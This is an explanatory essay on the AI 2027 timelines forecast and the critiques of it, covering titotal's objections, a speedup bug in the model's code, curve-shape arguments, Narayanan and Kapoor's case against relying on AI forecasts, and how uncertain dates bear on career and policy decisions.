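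The reply is correct. The example doesn't refute the curve, but it does reveal a defect in the program, which let users change one of two linked numbers without changing the other. Mowshowitz largely agreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thought the test was a good way to find where a model breaks, but that the break didn't matter for a forecast that always starts at 15 minutes.

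The remaining objection is that two numbers, T₀ and α, fix the date when the curve reaches infinity, and Lifland and Jurkovic set α at 10% without explaining why. They could fairly answer that they never used the curve near infinity, since the calculation stops at the threshold. But the curve reaches Lifland's threshold only eight months before infinity, in a stretch where the horizon depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape.

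### Reasons for expecting the curve to bend

The choice of shape needs an argument, and titotal thought the April forecast offered four weak ones.

One argument for faster timelines was backwards. AI Futures Project had noted that AI companies used to wait longer before releasing a model, with rumours of seven months for GPT-4 and about one month for Grok 3, and took this as a sign that progress was accelerating. But if two models came out 24 months apart, the older seven months after its training ended and the newer one month after, their training finished 30 months apart. The real pace was therefore slower than the release dates suggest. AI Futures Project withdrew the argument.

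Another argument was that METR's time horizons had doubled faster in 2024 and 2025. titotal answered that this could be a blip or the start of a faster but steady trend, and the authors agreed that the speedup was weak evidence.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast also suggested that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. If each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before, going from one month to two should take about 63% as long as going from one day to two. titotal doubted the claim for people and doubted it more for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. Mowshowitz disagreed with titotal, arguing that someone who can keep up an effort for a year has already solved most of the problem of keeping it up for ten.

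In April, the authors did not fully endorse the fourth argument, that a superhuman AI would have an infinite time horizon. By December they endorsed it and made it one of their two main arguments.

Lifland later repeated the argument on AXRP that steady doubling of the time horizon never reaches infinity, so the doublings must speed up at some point. This assumes that companies can build an AI with an infinite time horizon using a finite amount of effective compute.

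The weak step is the claim that better-than-human coding gives an infinite 80% horizon, because even a very capable AI might fail more often as tasks get longer. AI Futures Project considered human coders sped up a hundredfold. If they can make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed, and can tell when one has worked, their chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, where p is the chance that a single attempt works. This exceeds 80% once p reaches about 2%. The argument assumes that coders could recognise success even on a project lasting centuries, which is open to doubt. The group itself gave a "non-negligible" probability to a horizon that is huge but finite.

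The other argument is that doubling a one-minute horizon mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while doubling a horizon of years mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing mistakes. A project uses those skills repeatedly at every scale, so an AI that improves at them should improve on many long tasks at once. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* illustrates this with the example of human programmers, where a good one can write both short and long programs and a poor one can write neither.

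Both arguments support a bend somewhere in the curve, but not one that starts at 15 minutes and makes every doubling 10% shorter than the last. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard various jumps would be before working out what his answers implied. His estimates implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last when he compared jumps of hours with jumps of weeks, and 30% less when he compared weeks with years. By these estimates, the model's curve bends too sharply at first and too gently later. He kept the simple form because he found no better one that was equally simple, and because using 30% throughout would have fitted the past badly.

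Lifland had already changed the model in May 2025 so that superexponential growth could begin later. The new version had a 25% chance that growth was superexponential from the start, and the chance rose as the time horizon grew. titotal found this stranger than the original, because recent data could no longer justify superexponential growth that hadn't begun. But the change follows from the argument about skills, which is much stronger for horizons of years than for horizons of hours. Lifland also explained how much the dispute affected the forecast. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was roughly 25% in one May model and 40% in the other, and he said that someone certain that growth would never become superexponential on its own should still give more than 10%.

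### The speedup bug

Even the model's "exponential" branch curves upwards, because AI assistance speeds up research in every branch. titotal thought the label would mislead readers, and the authors later added a note that "exponential" describes growth before any such speedup. Running the speedup calculation backwards led to a more important discovery.

The model's algorithmic progress started at 1.1 times the speed it would have without AI help, based on Jurkovic's estimate that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. In titotal's backcast, the overall speed of AI progress was about 0.6 in 2022. That implied AI had sped up progress by well over half in three years, which contradicted Jurkovic's estimate. A speed below 1 is also impossible if 1 means no AI help. The formula in the code could produce a speed of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if the superhuman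 coder sped up research by just 17%. titotal concluded that the formula was unjustified.

AI Futures Project found that it was also not the formula Lifland had meant to use. He wanted the gain from AI to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 (a speed of 1.1) to 7.5 (a speed of 8.5). The code applied the constant percentage to the whole speed instead. If x is the fraction of the way to the superhuman coder, the two versions are:

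- as written: 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ˣ
- as intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)ˣ

The code's values and the ones Lifland intended both start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, so checking the endpoints would not have caught the mistake. Halfway between them, the code gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. At the same distance before the starting point, it gave 0.40 instead of 1.01.

A rough calculation shows the effect on a forecast. Suppose that at the 2024 pace of progress the superhuman coder is 60 months away, about the median in the original time-horizon method. If the speed of algorithmic progress is averaged with an unchanged speed for computing power, the superhuman coder arrives after 31 months in the code as written and 39 months in the intended version. This eight-month difference is close to the nine months AI Futures Project found when it reran the full simulation.

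The fix changed the backcasts in different ways:

| Backcast | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup from AI assistance | Falls below 1 in the past | Never falls below 1, and roughly matches the forecasters' own estimates |
| Time horizon, superexponential branch | Poor fit | Much better fit |
| Time horizon, exponential branch | Decent fit | Worse for the three earliest models, better from 2024 onwards |

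To test the speedup, the group collected six people's estimates of past speedups before looking at the corrected backcast. Three were Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, and the others were junior researchers working with the group. Their agreement with the model shows that it now matches what its makers believe about the past. Nobody had direct measurements to check whether those beliefs are accurate.

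The exponential branch had fitted well by accident. Its doublings take 4.5 months, much less than the historical seven, but the false slowdown to a speed of 0.6 stretched them to 7.5. Without the slowdown, the branch fits the historical data poorly. The superexponential branch already has long doublings in the past, and the slowdown had made them too long. titotal's own curve-fitting supports this explanation. Without any speedup, the best superexponential fit to METR's data had a first doubling of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%, close to the model's 4.5 months and 10%.

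AI Futures Project admitted that the superexponential fit was good partly by luck, since the group had not tried a backcast before publishing. It also argued against relying too heavily on backcasts, because METR's trend joins three sets of tasks with different properties, the earliest points come from very short tasks, and trends can change. These are fair reasons not to reject a model for missing a few old points, but the group should still have run the test, which would have exposed the bug before publication.

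### Numbers without error bars

The simulation drew most of its inputs from ranges but fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and α at 10%. titotal called it "crazy" to fix α when so much depended on it. Mowshowitz agreed that nearly every parameter should have had a range, and added that wider ranges make early dates more likely as well as late ones.

On the superexponential branch, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, α strongly affects when the horizon reaches Lifland's threshold. It takes 51 months if α is 5%, 37 if it is 10%, and 28 if it is 15%. But when Lifland added uncertainty about α in May, the median moved by only one month, because the early and late cases roughly cancel and more than half of the simulated runs didn't use that branch from the start. The objection was right, but it mainly affected the width of the distribution.

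The authors accepted that a range for the starting horizon would be reasonable but expected it to make little difference. That seems right for small errors. If the true horizon were half as long, one more doubling would be needed, adding four or five months before accounting for any speedup.

titotal had a better case on the doubling time. The authors had estimated the current rate and then extended it for years, which gives a lot of influence to a few recent models. They defended the choice as a compromise between the long-run and recent trends, and in December they added a phrase to the forecast to make it explicit. By then, though, they had raised their own median from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. With steady doublings and Lifland's threshold, that adds 16 to 24 months before any speedup, more than the bug did.

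GPT-5 shows how little one new model can settle, because the doubling time calculated from it depends on the start date. The model was released on August 7, 2025, and had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. AI Futures Project calculated a doubling time of about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and about four months counting from April 1, when the simulation starts. The second figure is too low because the group counted 3.2 months between April 1 and August 7 instead of 4.2. The corrected doubling time is a little over five months.

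### The RE-Bench fit and the published graph

Two of the objections concerned material that readers could easily mistake for part of the model.

For the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to past RE-Bench scores and showed it reaching 1.5 in 2026. titotal searched the code and did not find the curve there. The simulation used date ranges the forecasters had set by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

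The S-curve fit depended on a guess about the highest score anyone could reach. The forecasters set this ceiling at about 2.0 and reported that changing it by 0.25 moved the forecast date by only half a year. titotal pointed out that every ceiling they had tried was above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never have reached the required score. Fitting the ceiling to the data gave about 0.5, close to what AI had already scored. Lifland had a good answer to this last point in his June reply beneath titotal's post. He noted that reference solutions to the tasks already score 1.0, so a ceiling of about 0.5 must be wrong. The early points on an S-curve reveal very little about where it will level off, so the ceiling has to be set using outside knowledge.

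The authors maintained that a careful reader could see they had adjusted the fit, since the two forecasters had given different ranges, but they rewrote the passage anyway. They also conceded the larger criticism that the RE-Bench step served little purpose. It was left over from a version of the model from before METR's time horizons, and they had run out of time to rethink it.

The model also had inconsistencies. After RE-Bench, it assumed a doubling time of about three months, shorter than the current one, even in runs where the doubling time was supposed to stay constant. The authors accepted that this was badly done but thought it had little effect on the result.

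The graph was a more public mistake. A note in the scenario explained the forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027 and showed METR's data with a steeply rising curve through it. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and the curve had not come from the model. The graph also left out the two oldest AI models, which fitted the curve worst, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's prose, and Kokotajlo both plotted newer AI models against versions of the curve and presented the match as support for their prediction.

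Lifland apologised in June, after comparing the curve with simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. In December the group reported another error. The code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, so the curve didn't match its caption. The curve lay at the edge of the simulated runs, too high in 2025 and about right by early 2027.

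AI Futures Project argued that the mistake had understated its case, because the actual model predicted lower horizons for 2025 and the new AI models would have exceeded those predictions. That is correct, but the group acknowledged that the results were mainly evidence about the speed of doubling, while readers saw them presented as confirmation of a superexponential curve. Correcting the graph changed no forecast, but it did change what anyone could infer from new data points falling on the line.

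### Six curves through the same data

titotal ended with six curves, each of which fits METR's data if one accepts a plausible story about which points to ignore. The table gives the dates at which they reach Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds.

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, starting from the recent rate | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
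| The AI 2027 superexponential branch, with speedups and Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster trend of 2024–25 continues steadily | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently over the whole record | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of about ten hours | never | never |

The gently accelerating curve has three adjustable parameters, as does the superexponential curve, and the two are almost indistinguishable over the existing data. By 2030, however, the gently accelerating curve predicts a horizon of a few months, while the superexponential curve predicts an infinite one. According to titotal, 11 data points are far too few to constrain a model with six, nine or fourteen parameters.

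The authors liked this argument enough to say it could have appeared on their own blog, but they disagreed about the remedy. They thought they had to account somehow for any factor that probably matters, such as AI-assisted research, and they preferred an explicit parameter to a private adjustment. That is a reasonable defence of having many parameters, but it doesn't make the outputs better supported, because the value of an unmeasured parameter is still a judgement.

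titotal endorsed none of the curves and said they weren't equally likely, so the table can't serve as a rival distribution. It shows that the data rule out very little and that most of a forecast's precision comes from the weights people put on the stories. Lifland and Jurkovic had stated their weights. Their mixture had no branch in which progress stops at a ceiling, and AI Futures Project accepted that the model understated the uncertainty to some extent.

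### What the corrections added up to

titotal was not the only person to improve the model. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted Lifland's update of May 2025, in which the median of the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the speedup bug then moved it to November 2029. The table shows what each change did to that median.

| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
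| Modelling diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Correcting the speedup bug | 9 months later |
| Making the bend more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Adding uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | 3 months later |
| Adding uncertainty about α | 1 month later |
| Raising software's starting share of progress from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |

The rows add up to 30 months, but the actual shift was 27, partly because each simulation has some random error. Changes to the projected growth of computing power and the research workforce did not affect this median.

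The largest correction changed how the model converts research effort into algorithmic progress. In the April version, AI that made research five times as productive made algorithms improve five times as fast. In the May version, each doubling of cumulative research effort brought the same amount of progress, so each further step took more work than the last and extra AI labour sped up progress less. The correction did not resolve critics' objections to the superexponential curve, but it moved the forecast date more than twice as far as changing when the curve begins to bend.

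With Lifland's parameters, the corrections lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project called this change substantial but normal for the field, and both descriptions are fair. The April model gave dates more than two years too early by its authors' own standards, but the corrected model did not rule out 2027.

Lifland's all-things-considered median in April was 2030, so his allowance for errors and omissions was about as large as the errors turned out to be. That reflects well on his judgement, but he still had to reconsider the 2030 figure, because part of the allowance was for things the model left out, and fixing a bug doesn't address those.

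### How the exchange worked

Little of this would have come out if the forecast had been only a date and an explanation, but it included a program of about 300 lines that anyone could run. titotal also published the code for the new graphs, corresponded with the authors for weeks, and had Lifland check a draft for factual errors. The authors had invited criticism in advance on the AI 2027 website, promising $100 for each error found and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. They paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

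Both sides made mistakes. Lifland had put his May update online without announcing it, so most of the June critique addressed a version he had already replaced. titotal first claimed that the write-up left out the RE-Bench saturation dates, and called this its most clear-cut falsehood. After the authors pointed out that the dates were in a table, titotal apologised and withdrew the word "falsehood", but still objected that the text implied the fitted curve fed into the simulation.

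In the critique, titotal also simplified the model by running it once with median inputs instead of simulating the full distribution. AI Futures Project found that this made little difference to the predicted date. The group's own backcast differed somewhat from titotal's, but the superexponential branch fitted poorly in both, which confirmed the problem.

The authors took months to recognise their most consequential mistake, a bug. In his first reply, Lifland conceded the points about the graph, the release delays and RE-Bench, but judged that the critique would not significantly move his median. He added that he hadn't had time to look closely at the section on research speedups, where the bug was. He later edited the reply to say that a significant shift was plausible.

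## Objections to forecasting AI dates at all

Near the end of the critique, titotal argued that people should not base decisions on a model's predictions unless the model has strong conceptual support or validation against existing data. The AI 2027 model, in titotal's view, had neither, and fixing its bugs would not change that. By that standard, people probably should not rely on any published forecast of advanced AI.

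Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his student Sayash Kapoor had defended a similar standard a year earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They were writing about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but much of their argument also applies to dates.

### What gives a probability its authority

A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by counting similar past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's accident risk. The choice of cases might change that estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

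A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any they have seen hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency depends on size. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to estimate AI's computing needs from the brain's, which was Cotra's approach, but consider the assumptions far more tenuous than those behind the asteroid estimates.

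Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. Among people with strong forecasting records, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave probabilities near zero.

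A good track record might still justify trusting someone's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that it can't do so for very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a number below 1%. The second would call a one-in-a-million risk a 1% risk. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. To have a 95% chance of the better forecaster getting the better score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. (With a floor of ε, the numbers grow as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶.)

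### From extinction to dates

This last problem mostly doesn't affect forecasts of AI dates, because the probabilities are larger. Suppose milestones of some kind arrive by the forecast date 10% of the time, and one forecaster gives each a 30% chance while another gives each a 10% chance. After a few dozen independent forecasts, the second forecaster will have the better Brier score about 95% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones.

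Narayanan and Kapoor object that the milestones people can check tend not to matter. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little for policy, since exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

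Together, these points make a strong case against relying on any current AI date. Trends such as METR's time horizon are based on past data, but they don't give a date for anything people care about until someone chooses a threshold and a curve. Forecasters have no tested theory to guide those choices and no past cases, since no AI has yet replaced a leading company's engineers. Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds differed by a factor of 80. Forecasters must also allow for the chance that the whole model is wrong, and they can't use a model to calculate that allowance. The final number is therefore a judgement, and a forecaster who was accurate about nearer milestones may not be accurate about the first milestone of a new kind.

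This objection is correct about where the numbers come from, and it is a good reason for wide distributions, but not for expecting AI to arrive late. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the 2024 essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident in their claim that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if the probabilities were so unreliable.

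Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in a footnote to the essay. They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want governments to restrict freedom. That rule is reasonable for legislation, since a government owes the public an explanation for what it forbids, but it doesn't help anyone choose a career. Narayanan and Kapoor limited their objection accordingly, and allowed that such forecasts might help companies and other private decision makers. Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, went further and argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for long-run or unique events can be useful for policy as well.

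### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out, Narayanan and Kapoor published their own view of the future in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars review recent work, uses a legal example to explain how this affects timing. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor consider most generative AI progress so far to be invention and think diffusion has a long way to go.

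Their argument is therefore about a different milestone from the one in AI 2027. Someone could expect a superhuman coder in 2028 and still expect most law firms to work much as they do now in 2035.

A slow forecast also needs a basis, and Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay makes theirs harder to defend. They wrote that no set of comparison cases is clearly correct and that the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition, which applies to their own choice of electricity. They can fairly reply that researchers have studied the spread of many technologies, whereas nobody has seen an extinction caused by AI. But an AI that can do research, unlike electricity, might speed up both invention and its own adoption.

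In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor noted that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They found this strange, and asked how good a person's evidence had been if one product release could change that person's view of where AI is going. They also observed that rival worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

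By July 2026 Narayanan was attaching an explicit condition to the framework. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026) called it correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He took that possibility seriously but argued that no achievement in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition makes his view easier to test, but anyone who relies on the framework now has to judge how likely the discontinuity is, and how soon it might happen.

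### Choices that already assume a date

In the same talk, Narayanan told AI researchers that they had to decide whether they expected AI to replace them or to amplify their abilities, because the practical consequences are so different. Those who expect to be replaced within a few years might try to get rich quickly, while the others should build skills. In his view, those who wrongly choose the money will have wasted the best time in history to build skills.

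In an example with invented figures, a law degree leaves a student $600,000 better off if demand for lawyers holds up, and $250,000 worse off if AI removes that demand before the degree has paid for itself. Enrolling has the better expected result if the probability of the bad outcome is below 600/850, or about 71%. A student who enrols for the money without thinking about AI has in effect assumed that the probability is below that threshold.

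Mowshowitz used this kind of reasoning against titotal. He argued that people cannot wait for a model that would satisfy a physicist before they make decisions, so a probability with reasons attached helps them even if the model behind it is flawed. On this view, people without such a model would rely on unstated assumptions, which nobody can check or correct.

The example also shows that some decisions don't need a precise forecast. The student should enrol whether the probability is 10% or 60%. titotal recommended plans like this, which hold up under extreme uncertainty and don't "blow up in your face" if the forecast is badly wrong. But if the student can only narrow the probability to between 40% and 90%, neither choice is safe, and a better forecast would be worth having.

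Two commenters on titotal's critique disagreed about what to do in such a case. Anthony DiGiovanni argued that when the evidence is too ambiguous to favour an exact probability, people should use a range, and should count one option as better only if it is better at every probability in that range. Under this rule, the student may choose either option. Ryan Greenblatt replied that plausible ranges on these questions run almost from 0 to 1, so no option would count as better, and that people usually do better by acting on their best estimate after allowing for errors in the model. DiGiovanni denied that his rule paralyses anyone, since it doesn't favour inaction. The student can choose for other reasons, such as whether they would enjoy being a lawyer.

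In some careers, no single plan works well whether AGI comes early or late. In AI policy, someone who expects AGI within three years might join the current government now, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade becoming an expert. A compromise could be a poor plan in both cases. Lifland said he basically agreed with titotal that people shouldn't do things that will hurt them badly if AI comes late, but added that it is hard to follow that advice without at least a vague idea of how likely the possibilities are.

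A forecast can also lead people to make worse choices than they would have made without it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, according to the magazine Prospect. It also has 55% more radiologists than it did when Hinton spoke. Hinton, who has since withdrawn the prediction, had treated a forecast of what AI would be able to do as a forecast of what hospitals would do. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and diffusion would have made this mistake clear.

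### When a bad model is worse than none

In the comments on titotal's critique, JWS rejected the idea that a poor model is always better than no model, and cited the economist Paul Samuelson as an example. In the 1961 edition of his textbook *Economics*, Samuelson suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one as early as 1984, and more probably by 1997.

Dates like these depend on the assumed growth rates. If the Soviet economy starts at half the size of the American one and grows three percentage points a year faster, it catches up in about 23 years. With a two-point advantage it takes 35 years, with one point 70, and with none it never catches up. By 1980 Samuelson had moved his dates to 2002 and 2012. The early date was 23 years away in 1961 and still 22 years away in 1980. He had revised the date but kept the premise that the Soviet economy would keep growing faster,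 despite two decades of evidence against it. The Soviet economy had not come close to catching up when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

The example shows that a numerical model can mislead people for decades. But the fault lay in one input, which was easy to find in the model. A reader in 1970 could have asked what would happen if the growth advantage disappeared. Someone who merely felt that communism was winning would have been equally wrong and harder to correct. The model did the most harm to readers who took its dates as a finding without questioning the input.

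A small calculation makes this more exact. Suppose that a person's unaided guess at a date is typically off by 10 years and a model's by 20, with no bias in either, and that the person averages the two. If w is the weight on the model and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the typical error of the average is

√((1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 20² + 2w(1 − w) × ρ × 10 × 20)

| Weight on the model | Typical error, unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Typical error, related errors (ρ = 0.5) |
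|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 20% | 8.9 years | 10.6 years |
| 40% | 10.0 years | 12.2 years |
| 50% | 11.2 years | 13.2 years |
| 100% | 20.0 years | 20.0 years |

A model twice as inaccurate as a person's judgement can still improve their forecast if its errors are uncorrelated with theirs and it gets less than 40% of the weight. Above 40%, it makes the forecast worse. If the correlation is 0.5 or more, giving the model any weight makes the forecast worse, because it mostly repeats the person's mistakes and adds larger ones.

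Both dangers came up in the debate over AI 2027. titotal worried that casual readers would give the forecast too much weight because they would see the graphs and code and assume that the results were rigorous. A commenter on titotal's LessWrong post worried that the output was correlated with the authors' intuitions, suspecting that they had tuned the free parameters until the two matched. Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this but probably had to some extent. He also said that the modelling had changed his dates and Kokotajlo's, which is some evidence that it did more than reproduce what they already believed.

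JWS's other example was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people used in the 2010s to justify spending cuts across Europe. Critics later found that a spreadsheet error had left several countries out of an average. They could find and correct the error because the calculation was explicit, but governments had already acted on the paper. An explicit model is easier to correct than a hunch, but that protects people only if someone checks the model before they rely on it.

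### Whether a critic needs a rival model

In his first reply to titotal, Lifland called the AI 2027 model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to do better. He thought a flawed model was worth publishing because it shows readers where a forecast comes from and gives others something to improve. Ben West, another commenter, asked which models met titotal's standard and said that if none did, he was confused about how titotal thought people should make decisions.

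titotal declined to offer one. Any attempt "would probably also be very shaky", and turning a few confident beliefs into yearly probabilities would only make people overconfident. One of those beliefs was that a software-only singularity (runaway progress from AI improving its own software, without more computing power) will not work. Commenters defended the refusal. One on LessWrong wrote that an analysis "isn't graded on a curve", so being the best available doesn't make it good. Gregory Lewis pointed out that titotal had recommended an alternative, namely robust plans. He added that anyone who does want models should use a wide collection of them, including some in which progress stalls, and give AI 2027 very little weight.

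West and titotal were partly answering different questions. A critic can show that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion without having one of their own, but advice about decisions requires more than that. titotal wrote that even AI 2027's broad distributions were "severe underestimates" of the uncertainty, which implies a wider distribution, and Lifland reasonably wanted to know how much of it fell before 2030. titotal could have answered with a rough range without claiming to know a precise date.

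Another commenter, Arepo, thought the answer depended on how people used the forecast. The model could support the claim that nobody should dismiss 2027 out of hand, but not a large shift of charitable money towards preparing for AGI in that year. This seems right, because the first claim would hold even if the model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 were several times too high, while the case for moving the money might not.

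A rival forecast can be simple. Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, said in the same discussion that he had built one from METR's data, with a median of 2030 and a probability of less than 10% for 2027. He thought fewer of titotal's objections applied to his forecast, but conceded that it didn't allow for enough uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

### Telling scepticism from dismissal

In his November essay *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. He calls his position "responsible" scepticism. He accepts that AI is improving quickly, and he doesn't dismiss current models as fancy autocomplete or confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall. He also grants that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the fast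 forecasts might be right.

Four questions help to distinguish a sound objection from a dismissal. Does the critic name the premise they dispute? Would the objection count less against a forecast of slow progress? Does the critic say what evidence would change their mind? Do they offer a different distribution? A sound objection can fail one of these tests, but a forecaster cannot use a remark that fails all four to revise a forecast.

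*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) responds to AI Futures Project, which gave a 35–65% chance that, by the end of 2027, AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project drew on METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic was accelerating. Tadepalli replied that this is evidence about AI automating AI research, but not about the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that matches experts in every field. That step might depend on collecting data outside AI research. Readers can use the objection to identify which evidence to look for, and Tadepalli admits not having thought enough about the bottleneck to argue for it.

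The subtitle of economist John Quiggin's October 2026 essay *The Singularity has been postponed*, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is much closer to a dismissal. The joke gives no premise, and it applies equally to a forecast of 2046 and one of 2028. If it means that the date keeps receding, it doesn't fit the Metaculus median, which fell from about fifty years away in 2020 to about seven in early 2026, though that drop doesn't show that the Metaculus forecasters are right. The essay itself (Quiggin, 2026) has more substance. It reprints his 2005 review of a book by Kurzweil, including an argument about Moore's law and the demand for computing. An argument can still be good after 21 years, but a reader should ask what would have changed Quiggin's mind in that time.

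Slow forecasts attract blunt rejections too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view "deeply wrong", specifically rejecting the idea that AI is merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It also challenges their choice of comparison cases, but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. If AI is too unlike electricity for electricity's slow spread to be informative, that removes a reason to expect slow change but is not evidence that the change will come by 2030.

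The podcast Doom Debates was harsher about the 2024 essay. Its show notes for *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) describe the essay as "contributing nothing to the discourse" beyond "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology", the theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them on evidence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had written that they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They doubted that anyone could justify these particular numbers well enough for governments to act on them, and someone who understands Bayesian reasoning can share that doubt.

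The more careful critics are also weak on some of these questions. Narayanan and Kapoor name their premises, and Narayanan has said what would end his framework's usefulness, but the 2024 essay deliberately examines only reasons forecasts might be too high. titotal gave no distribution but did name a test, asking in a January 2026 comment on the original critique for some attempt to validate the newer AI Futures model against actual data. In the same comment, titotal judged that METR's plain exponential had so far held up better than the AI 2027 curve.

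### The title and the tone

titotal called the critique "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models". Mowshowitz praised the contents but objected to the word "bad", since readers would have known without it that titotal disagreed. The AI researcher Neel Nanda defended it. titotal had already discussed the details with the authors in private, and the post was meant to tell a wider audience that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige. Many people read only the title, Nanda added, and a title has little room. Mowshowitz granted that the title suited that goal, but he would have hoped for a different one, such as offering a helpful critique.

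Others thought Mowshowitz was applying his standard to only one side, because he hadn't objected when AI 2027 used a gripping story and a large publicity campaign to make early dates respectable. The scenario's defenders answered that it had gone through many rounds of review before publication and that its title didn't attack anyone's work. The review is weaker support than it sounds, because Lifland said that almost none of the reviewers had looked at the timelines model, which had received about 5% as much effort as the story.

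A more specific title would have been fairer to people who read only the title, though so many separate objections are hard to fit into one line. The word "bad" didn't affect the argument, and the authors still paid titotal and corrected their work.

The economist Tyler Cowen thought the episode vindicated his view that warnings about AI need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that titotal's public critique was the peer review. The critique was more detailed than the reviews many papers get, but it came after the forecast had spread widely, whereas a journal's referees would have seen the model before publication.

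When a commenter on LessWrong suggested that AI 2027 needed a clearer warning that its graphs depended on intuitive choices, Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, agreed that it should perhaps have had one. He hesitated to add it because people outside his community might conclude that the model was useless, when he thought it was fairly informative. He conceded that this might be motivated reasoning, and that he had been frustrated with earlier forecasters for the same omission.

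## The rebuilt model of December 2025 and its simpler rival

Corrections had moved the AI 2027 model's date back by more than two years but had not changed its basic design. On 31 December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced that design with *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group had previously used one model for the arrival of a superhuman coder and another for what came afterwards. The new model covers the whole period from present-day AI to superintelligence in a single simulation, and it puts full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did. Six weeks later, Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time horizon study, published a model with a quarter as many parameters and got a similar date.

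### Three stages

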